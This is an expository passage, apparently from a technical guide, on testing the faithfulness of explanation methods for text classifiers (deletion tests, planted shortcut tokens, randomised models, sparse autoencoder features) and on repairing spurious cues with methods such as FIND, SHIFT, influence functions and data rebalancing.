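LIME has an advantage in these tests because it fits a model of how the output changes when words are removed, and the tests also remove words. Lyu and colleagues point out that any test of this kind treats one explanation method, deletion, as the truth. A gradient can correctly describe how the output responds to a small change in a word and still score poorly on a test that removes the whole word.

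### Texts the model has never seen

Deleting "battery" and "died" leaves "The screen is bright but the". Part of the fall to 35% may therefore be an erratic response to a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data.

One remedy is to remove the top-ranked words from the training texts as well, train a new classifier, and measure how much accuracy falls. The new classifier is then used to texts with missing words. When Hooker and colleagues tried this with images in 2019, the retrained networks still reached decent accuracy with 90% of the input removed. Some of the accuracy drop in ordinary deletion tests may therefore occur because the inputs are unfamiliar. But Lyu and colleagues note that this method tests the retrained model rather than the one being explained.

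A newer approach blanks out words at random. Each word's embedding stays intact with a probability equal to the word's score, and otherwise becomes a list of zeros. The evaluator repeats this many times and measures how much the model's output changes on average. This tests all the scores and avoids an arbitrary cut-off. However, Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that methods that give higher scores on average do better at preserving the prediction, whether or not they rank the words well, because they keep more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20, and the random scores beat all six established methods in the comparison on this measure.

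Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that each method keeps the same average share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, one method might give two words the scores 0.81 and 0.09, and another might give them 0.9 and 0.3. The first keeps 45% of the words on average and the second 60%. Taking the square root of the first method's scores ($\alpha = 0.5$) turns them into 0.9 and 0.3, so the two explanations differ only in scale.

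Even with this correction, the differences between methods are small. When Huang and Chan removed high-scoring words from the input of Mistral, a language model with seven billion weights, nine sets of scores averaged between 0.490 and 0.520 over five tasks. The random set averaged 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when the shared target $\pi$ was above about a half. Huang and Chan can't say whether the methods rank the most important words badly or the models need more context to do the task. Zeroed embeddings are also still unlike natural text, so the original problem remains, though it is smaller.

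For a single prediction, rewriting the sentence by hand may be the better test. "The screen is bright and the battery lasts" is ordinary English, so if the label changes, ungrammatical text is unlikely to be the reason.

### Randomising the model

A true explanation should depend on what the model has learned. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations do, using four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, short film reviews, long film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession.

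For each combination, they trained two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and gave nearly always the same labels. They also made an "untrained" classifier by giving random weights to the layers that turn the encoder's output into a label. They compared the classifiers' lists of the top 25% of words in each text. The overlap is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of five words share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Two random lists of five from a text of 20 words would overlap by about 15% on average.

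| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

A method that tracks what the classifier learned should have a much higher overlap in the left column than in the right, and only SHAP does. The two overlaps were within 10 points in 14 of the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset with plain gradients, and in none with SHAP.

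These results are weaker evidence against gradients than they seem. The "untrained" classifier had random weights only in its top layers and kept the trained classifier's encoder, which does nearly all the computation. Gradients pass back through that encoder to reach the words, so it isn't surprising that they still rank the same words highly. A stricter test would randomise the encoder too, one layer at a time from the top down, to see when the ranking changes.

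The overlap between the two trained classifiers is also hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues observe that different sorting programs can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Two classifiers can likewise reach the same label for different reasons. If a review contains four complaints, one classifier may rely on the first and the other on the last. An overlap of 68% could then accurately reflect a real difference between the classifiers.

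Zafar and colleagues also counted how many words they had to remove, in order of importance, before the label changed. Every method did better than random scores, on the untrained classifiers as well as the trained ones. Zafar and colleagues treat this as another failure, but a good method ought to find the words that influence an untrained classifier. A high faithfulness score does not show whether the classifier has learned anything sensible.

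### Planting a shortcut

Different methods of explaining the same BERT classifier gave very different scores to the word "eastwood" in one sentence from a film review. The length of the gradient ranked it highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on famous names couldn't tell which ranking was right. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem by training classifiers so that they already knew what the predictions depended on.

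They copied texts from the training data and inserted an artificial token, "#0" or "#1", into each copy. They labelled copies with "#0" as 0 and copies with "#1" as 1, regardless of the text's content. Adding the copies made the training data 20% larger. The results showed that the classifier trained on this larger set relied on the tokens. It labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing them correctly, while a classifier trained only on the original data got 50% of the same texts right, no better than guessing.

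Two harder shortcuts involved pairs of tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" affected the label only if another special token also appeared in the text. In the other, both tokens appeared and the label depended on which came first. For short film reviews, the table shows what share of the one or two top-ranked tokens, depending on the shortcut, were planted. Random guessing would find a single planted token about 5% of the time.

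| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: with a second token | BERT: order of two | LSTM: one token | LSTM: with a second token | LSTM: order of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 72% | 83% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

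The plain gradient, the simplest method, was nearly perfect on BERT, while integrated gradients, which has much stronger theoretical support, missed the single shortcut token in most texts. Replacing the all-zero baseline with BERT's mask token raised integrated gradients' success on that shortcut from 29% to 71%, still far below the plain gradient. On the LSTM, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient on the harder shortcuts, so a developer can't choose one method for every model.

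With the all-zero baseline, integrated gradients did exactly as badly on BERT as gradient times input. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector before the first layer. Shrinking an embedding towards zero then has almost no effect until it vanishes, so the path from the baseline to the text contains little information.

A success rate of about 50% on a pair usually means that the method found one token and missed the other, which could be far down the list. In the LSTM for toxic comments, when one token counted only if the other was present, a reader using gradient length would have had to go through 26 words on average to find both.

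Anyone with the training data can repeat this test with their own classifier. Planting a shortcut in a copy takes one extra training run, and the method that finds the shortcut is a reasonable choice for the real classifier. The result applies only to shortcuts of the same kind. An artificial token that decides the label by itself is easier to find than a common word that changes the label only in some texts. Bastings and colleagues also trained each classifier only once, so small differences in their table may not be reliable.

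### Data with nothing to find

The opposite test removes every valid reason for a prediction from the data. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. The sequences consisted of full stops and commas, a mix of "table", "the" and full stops, or a shuffled set of punctuation marks. As expected with random labels, the classifiers did no better than chance on new sequences.

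If a method has no bias of its own, the token it ranks highest should be equally likely to appear in each of the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ten training runs for each type of data. For BERT, plain gradients scored between 0.39 and 0.53, and LIME between 0.15 and 0.24. For ModernBERT on the sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients were strongly biased towards the beginning of the text (0.66). Integrated gradients had a weaker position bias there but tended to rank full stops above commas.

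Some of this bias may come from the classifiers themselves. Even when trained on random labels, a network may give more weight to certain positions because of its pretraining. But all six methods explained the same networks and gave different results, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. The methods that differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the problem. Both were close to zero for every method because these classifiers' probabilities hardly changed, whichever tokens were removed.

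The plain gradient was therefore the best method for finding a planted shortcut in BERT, but also the most biased when there was nothing to find. Both results can hold if a strong cue outweighs the bias. A high score on the first word is more suspect when the classifier is unsure of its label.

A similar check works on real texts. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each described a cause and an effect, and gave them to a classifier in all six orders. The sentence with the strongest evidence should contain the top-ranked word wherever it is placed, so the top-ranked word should come from each position equally often. With BERT, it came from the last sentence slightly too often. A developer can shuffle the sentences of a few hundred product reviews in the same way, if the order doesn't change their meaning.

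### Predicting what the classifier will do

An explanation that describes a rule should help someone predict the classifier's labels on new texts. For example, someone who knows that a classifier treats "not" as negative wherever it occurs should be able to predict that it will mislabel "not bad at all". To test the rule, people or a second model predict the classifier's labels on new texts with and without the explanation. If their predictions are more accurate with it, that is evidence for the rule.

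The goal here is to predict the classifier's own labels, including its mistakes. Texts where the rule gives a different label than common sense would suggest make a better test, because anyone can guess that a classifier will call a glowing review positive. Lyu and colleagues consider predicting labels this way a sensible test but warn about explanations that reveal the label. A written explanation that ends with "so the review is negative" makes the label trivial to predict but doesn't explain how the classifier chose it.

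### Changing a learned feature

Scores for learned features need the same scrutiny as scores for words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares such scores with the effects of changing the features. It uses short film reviews from the SST-2 collection and a small text generator, GPT-2 Small, with a 32,768-feature SAE at layer 7.

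They trained probes to predict a review's sentiment from the features, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction. Then they raised the activations of 116 features inside GPT-2, one feature at a time, and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful" as the next word.

When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. However, their rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of the methods reliably predicted whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". The plain weights of a linear probe predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.41.

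Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. All three methods analysed the same probe, so they could agree about the probe and still be wrong about GPT-2.

The SHAP scores explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2's own output, and the probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses. This mismatch is the main reason not to judge SHAP by this result. The linear probe's SHAP values were exact, yet their correlation with the size of the effects was only 0.26. The measured effects are imperfect too. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added or deleted sentiment in a sentence, the difference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in only 70% to 77% of cases. In a fine-tuned classifier, one can instead score the features' contributions to the real logits, which should bring the scores closer to the measured effects.

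Those edited sentences also provided a test with a known answer. In 100 pairs, the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence. In another 100, they deleted the only sentiment word. The methods had to identify the features whose activation had changed. SHAP's AUC was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where guessing would give 0.5. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP's scores are therefore a poor guide to what is missing from a text. To find out whether a classifier rejected a job application because it didn't mention a degree, it is better to compare the application with a version that does.

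Inactive features can distort such comparisons. Switching off a feature that wasn't active has no effect, so a method can look accurate just by giving inactive features low scores. For the neural probe, SHAP scores for the individual sentence correlated with the size of the effects at 0.35, compared with −0.22 for scores averaged over many sentences. Among active features only, the averaged scores did better, at 0.37 compared with 0.08 for the individual sentence.

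### When a successful edit misleads

Switching off an SAE feature can change more than that feature, because an SAE never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly. Suppose the hidden state is (1.0, 0.5), the SAE rebuilds it as (0.9, 0.3), and the feature in question contributes (0.4, 0). Removing the feature from the rebuilt state gives (0.5, 0.3). The second coordinate has changed too, although the feature has nothing to do with it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend applying only the intended change to the original state:

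$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $D$ contains the decoder's directions and $z$ and $z'$ are the activations before and after the edit. In the example this gives (0.6, 0.5). The same edit with a random direction of equal length shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have caused.

Even a clean edit that has the expected effect can suggest the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of three coordinates, where the output is the sum of the second and third and the first has no effect. Text A has the hidden state (2, 0, 1) and text B has (0, 0, 0). Their outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate.

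Now suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the concept, and copies A's value along it into B. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The patch wrongly appears to confirm the theory because it took information from a coordinate that the network ignores and wrote it into one that is zero for both texts. Copying the coordinates separately reveals the mistake, since copying only the first or only the second leaves B's output at 0, while copying only the third raises it to 1.

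### Random models and random dictionaries

An SAE's features can have clear names even if the model it was trained on has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models on the usual tests of automatically generated names, and the SAEs rebuilt the hidden states about equally well.

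A plausible explanation is that a random transformer still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to the word "battery". Such a feature is easy to name, and the name predicts its activations, but the model didn't have to learn anything to produce it. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are, as well as comparing them with features from a random model. A feature that responds to complaints in many different wordings would be better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word.

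Another control randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. Probes that used the five best features were only 3% to 8% worse with these versions. When training could move the decoder's directions only slightly from their random starting values, the SAE rebuilt hidden states about as well as a fully trained one, and sometimes better. Good reconstruction and useful probes therefore don't prove that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

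Neither control shows that a trained model's features are meaningless, since very different features can have similar averages. But they do set a minimum standard that is easy to apply to a classifier. ClassifSAE trains so quickly on BERT that repeating an analysis with a randomised BERT takes little extra work. If the randomised model also produces a feature called "late delivery", the feature's name and activations are no evidence that the real classifier learned the concept.

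### How much evidence a claim needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about SAE features as weak, moderate or stronger. They require more evidence for a claim about how the model works than for a claim about what a feature responds to. The table extends this idea to words and layers. For each claim, it gives the minimum evidence that would justify repeating the claim to someone who has to act on it.

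| Claim | Not enough | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "These words caused this label" | The words look sensible, or several methods agree on them | Removing them matters more than removing random words, a natural rewording has the expected effect, and the method finds planted shortcuts in the same type of model |
| "The classifier follows this rule" | The rule fits the examples that suggested it | The rule predicts labels on new texts, including texts where common sense would predict something else |
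| "This layer holds information about negation" | A probe is accurate on its training texts | The probe works on new texts and clearly beats the same probe on random tags and on an untrained model |
| "This feature means late delivery" | The texts that activate it most fit the name | The name predicts activation on new texts, including closely related ones that don't fit it |
| "The classifier uses this feature" | The feature is active when the label appears, or has a high attribution score | Changing only this feature moves the real logits as expected, and by more than a random change of equal size |
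| "This is how the classifier reaches the label" | One edit or patch produces the expected label | Edits to each proposed step have the predicted effects, natural rewordings agree, and tests of other routes rule them out |
| "Changing this feature repairs the classifier" | A few chosen examples improve | Errors fall on new texts by more than with a simpler fix, and performance elsewhere doesn't suffer |

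## Finding and removing a wrong cue

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The classifier labelled 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but only 57.3% of a set of web pages about the same two subjects, with 819 pages on each.

LIME's word scores suggested the reason. The words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The word was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. The test posts came from the same discussion groups, so the shortcut worked on them too.

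The researchers removed many such words by hand and trained the classifier again. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test score would have kept the original version, which did worse on the web pages.

Crowd workers who knew nothing about machine learning could do this cleaning too. Ten of them each looked at ten posts, with up to ten important words marked in each, and chose words to delete. After retraining, new workers cleaned the resulting classifiers, and others then cleaned them a third time. Each chain of three workers took just under 11 minutes and deleted about 200 words. Accuracy improved on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

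This classifier was a support vector machine, an older type of model, and took single words as its inputs. In a neural network, a developer can also try to remove a cue inside the model.

### The steps of a repair

Either way, a careful repair has five steps:

1. Collect errors, preferably on texts from a different source than the training data.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cue, using word scores, hidden features or whatever the misclassified texts have in common.
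3. Confirm it by changing the cue in some texts and checking whether the predictions change.
4. Remove the cue from the texts or from the model, or change the training data so that it no longer predicts the label.
5. Measure accuracy on the original kind of data and on data where the cue is absent or misleading.

A small drop in accuracy on the original data is normal after removing a wrong cue, because the cue did predict the label there. Whether the drop is worth accepting depends on the kind of text the classifier will label.

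The third step is needed even when a cue is strongly correlated with a label, because the classifier may not rely on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the whole procedure in *UNMASK* and found such a case in classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher than for other pairs. However, neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the paper's criteria for relying on this pattern.

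For the test, one language model rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checked the result. The researchers measured how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, so two classifiers trained on the same data can need different repairs.

In a check of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label. But if a text contained several patterns, the edits could remove them together, so the measured effect of one pattern may include the effects of others.

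The test is less informative for words that express the label itself. On film reviews, it detected no reliance on any of 13 patterns of sentiment words. To remove a word like "wonderful" while keeping the review positive, the rewriting model has to leave or add other praise. The result therefore shows only that BERT doesn't depend on that particular word, and BERT may still use it when it is present.

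### Masking the features of a CNN

FIND, a method by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, lets people remove cues inside a neural network. They tested it in 2020 on CNNs with 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. For each filter, they made a word cloud of the training phrases that max-pooling selected, showing phrases with higher values in larger type.

Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested, or answered that it could be either. If the majority didn't choose the class that the filter's output weights favoured, FIND switched the filter off. In symbols, it changes the output layer to

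$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W}\odot\mathbf{Q})\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{Q}$ contains a 0 for every weight of a masked filter and a 1 for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. It then retrains only the output layer, on the original training data.

A preliminary experiment tested whether people can judge filters from word clouds. On restaurant reviews, masking the ten filters that workers had rated best lowered the macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) from 0.732 to 0.676. Masking the ten they had rated worst raised it to 0.743.

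The researchers then applied FIND to 20 Newsgroups. They had already removed the headers and footers, but many of the phrases that counted as evidence for the atheism class still contained people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Based on the workers' votes, they masked an average of 14.3 of the 30 filters. They masked six filters in a second classifier, which was trained on clothing reviews.

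| Training data | Test data | Macro F1 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 Newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The gain on the web pages is nearly three times the loss on the original posts. The clothing classifier gained little, probably because it had fewer bad cues. One of its masked filters responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews of children's clothes but don't express an opinion.

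These results don't show how much of the gain came from the workers' choices. Masking 14 random filters and retraining the output layer would have been a useful comparison. The experiment on restaurant reviews suggests that the choice matters, but it didn't measure performance on a new kind of text.

### When one filter detects two things

FIND also reduced gender bias in a classifier that labelled short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. The measure of bias was the *false positive equality difference*,

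$$\mathrm{FPED}=\sum_{t\in\{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}}\lvert \mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\rvert,$$

where FPR is the share of surgeons whom the classifier labels as nurses, and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the same share among biographies that mention one gender. If the classifier mislabels 10% of all surgeons, but 2% of the men and 22% of the women, the difference is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. A second measure, FNED, does the same for nurses labelled as surgeons.

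The researchers told the workers not to treat gender as evidence of a profession. The workers' votes masked about 11 filters and reduced both measures. But on a second task, the detection of abusive tweets, the same procedure made the bias worse:

| Filters masked | Surgeon or nurse: FPED | FNED | Macro F1 | Abusive or not: FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
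| By workers' votes | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| All with prominent gender words | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

Many filters in the abuse detector responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers correctly answered that these phrases were relevant to abuse, so the filters stayed. The retrained output layer may have relied more on the remaining filters after 12 others were removed, which would explain the increase in bias.

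The last row of the table shows the result when one person masked every filter with prominent gender words, whatever else it detected. This reduced the bias in both tasks, but in the abuse detector it meant masking 18 of the 30 filters, some of which also detected real abuse. Masking can't separate a good cue from a bad one in the same filter.

The method is also hard to extend to other networks. On an LSTM trained on restaurant reviews, masking the units that workers rated best did less damage than masking those rated in the middle, so the word clouds probably misrepresented what those units did. BERT has 768 features before its output layer, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest masking attention heads instead to save work.

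### Removing features from a sparse autoencoder

SAE features are meant to separate patterns that hidden units mix together. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a repair method called SHIFT and tests it on Bias in Bios, the dataset that also supplied FIND's biographies of surgeons and nurses.

The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The labels were therefore equally consistent with classifying by gender and classifying by profession. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

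The classifier was a linear output layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues used SAEs for the model's embeddings, attention, MLPs and hidden states. They estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's predictions using gradients, read examples for the 67 features with the largest effects, and judged 55 of these features irrelevant to the profession. One of the 55 responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely as next words. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

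Switching off the 55 features gave these results on the balanced test data:

| Method | Correct profession | Label matches gender | Correct profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Only similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the output layer | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
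| 55 hidden units, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT with retraining comes close to that and is about as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. It also does much better than switching off hidden units, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose those units. They also tried to judge hidden units by reading examples, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the units.

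*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, turns this kind of experiment into a score:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{original}}}.$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on balanced data. SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, so it closed 86% of the gap to the classifier trained on balanced data.

This was an easy test, though, because most of the repair didn't require anything the later layers compute. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that switching off only the ten features at the embedding layer, which depend on single tokens, gives 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group.

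The post also tested a much simpler repair, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts and training a new classifier. This reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, but the new classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

A commenter on the post accepted the main criticism but pointed out that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody has noticed, while deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. That would be SHIFT's main advantage for a developer, but the experiment didn't really test it, because Marks and colleagues had built the training data around gender and knew what to look for when they judged the features.

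### Ranking features by the errors they accompany

SAEfarer, a tool by Kerrigan and colleagues, is meant to help find unknown cues. They tried it on a BERT classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Only eight of the SAE's 6,144 features are active for each token.

The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the tool ranks the features by how often that combination occurs among the texts that activate them. For example, if a feature is active in 200 articles and the classifier labels 50 of them "business" although they are about science or technology, the feature scores 25% for that error. The user can read examples for the highest-ranking features and type in new text to see what activates them.

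Five PhD students who worked on explaining models each explored the classifier for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful and identified features that were common in misclassified articles. For some of these features, the examples made the classifier's errors look reasonable. But the tool displayed only a few words around each active token, so the students couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong label. They also couldn't interpret some features, and one student said the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool's usefulness.

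The rankings count weak activations as much as strong ones, even though weak ones are often less specific. For example, a feature that responded strongly to the Space Shuttle also responded weakly to "shuttled" in a story about buying food.

More importantly, the rankings show only correlation. A feature might be common in misclassified articles because it detects a difficult subject, not because it causes the errors. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't switch off any features or measure the effect of a repair. SAEfarer therefore helps with the second step of the procedure, but the remaining steps still have to follow.

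### Tracing an error to training examples

A developer can also look for the cause of an error in the training data. *Influence functions* estimate how the loss on a misclassified text $t$, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z,t)=-\nabla L(t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. A positive result means the example made the error worse.

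Suppose a model has only two weights and $H$ has no effect on the product. If the gradient is (2, 1) for the misclassified text and (−1, 0) for a training example, the influence is +2, so the example was harmful. A training example with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of −3, so it was helpful. For the harmless comment that contained "intellectual", the most harmful training examples might be sarcastic insults that use the same word.

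*Self-influence*, the effect of a training example on its own loss, can help find mislabelled examples without starting from a misclassified text. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples often have high self-influence because the model has to change to fit them, while other examples help it fit the correctly labelled ones. People can then check the labels of the highest-ranking examples first.

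The results depend heavily on how a program approximates $H$. For BERT, this matrix would have about 12 quadrillion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) compared several methods for correcting wrong labels in a collection of small photographs. On one version of the labels, 5% to 95% of the replacements were correct, depending on the method, and the paper's own method did best. *f-INE* (2025) addresses how randomness in training changes the scores. In a test with 20% of digit labels wrong, its method found on average 3.83% more of the wrong labels than ordinary influence functions did, but was no better than TracIn, an older method.

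Harmful examples can also have correct labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), researchers deliberately changed some training labels. All ten of the most harmful examples for one misclassified digit had changed labels, but only three did for one misclassified chest X-ray, where the harmful examples included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

All these tests used images. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied the approach to language, but success with digits is weak evidence of how reliable the method would be for a fine-tuned BERT.

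Shortcuts are particularly hard to find with self-influence because they often occur in correctly labelled examples. The posts that contained "Posting" really were about atheism, and there were so many of them that the others supported the model's prediction for each one. Relabelling wouldn't fix such a cue, so the developer would have to delete it or add posts about Christianity that also contain it.

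Someone who finds a group of suspicious training examples can test their effect by removing or correcting them, retraining the classifier, and comparing it with one retrained after removing an equal number of random examples.

### Changing the data instead

Once the cue is known, rebalancing the data may be better than editing the model. Ravuru and Srivastava compared the two approaches on a toxic-comment classifier. They first had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose patterns, written as short programs, such as a test for certain words. They kept ten patterns whose correlation with a label also appeared in a second part of the data.

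These programs can sort the comments automatically. For each pattern, the researchers formed four groups, toxic and harmless comments with and without the pattern, and sampled them equally, so that the pattern no longer predicted the label. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, such as a religion or gender, and reported the lowest of the 16 results:

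| Repair | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Retrain the output layer on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tune the whole model on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Train alongside a simple model that sees only the cues | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Erase the cues' directions from the hidden states | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Retraining the output layer on balanced groups worked best. BERT's accuracy on all comments fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%, and its accuracy on the worst group was similar to the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups. Erasing directions helped less, although it is closer to what FIND and SHIFT do. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test SHIFT, so their comparison doesn't show whether removing carefully chosen SAE features would work better.

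The methods ranked differently on the task with pairs of sentences. BERT tended to predict that one sentence follows from another if they share many words, as in "The nurse called the surgeon" and "The surgeon called the nurse". On a test designed to expose this, the original classifier got 52.4% right. Training it alongside a simple model of the cues, with extra weight for underrepresented groups, raised this to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by at most 1.2 points. Retraining only the output layer lowered accuracy on the original data by 3.4 points without a compensating gain, and erasing directions lowered it by about 15. A cue that depends on how two sentences relate may be spread too widely through BERT for a change at the output layer to correct it.

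Confirming the cues first made little difference to the repair. On the toxicity task, BERT scored 71.8% when the repair used only the nine patterns that had passed a stricter test of their individual effect, and 70.7% when it used all ten. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Researchers still need the confirmation to claim that the classifier relied on a cue, but a developer who only wants a better classifier may be able to rebalance every suspicious pattern and measure the result.

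The search for cues mattered more. Word statistics alone produced a list of ten insults and missed all eight identities, while the language model's patterns covered six of them. However, the language model can propose only cues that a short program can detect, which excludes many differences of topic or style. A person reading SAE features might notice some of these differences.

Even a good list of cues doesn't suit every repair method. When BERT trained alongside a simple model of the cues, the worst-group result was 69.3% with the list of insults and 66.0% with the language model's patterns. With the language model's patterns, BERT wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities but missed more of the toxic comments aimed at them.

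## Building a classifier that shows its reasons

A developer who expects people to ask for reasons can build a classifier that computes its label from those reasons, instead of explaining a finished classifier afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends this for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

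### Rudin's argument, tested on text

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be partly wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanatory model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the rest, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them. Even one that nearly always agrees may use different information from the black box. For example, ProPublica journalists studied COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They fitted a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

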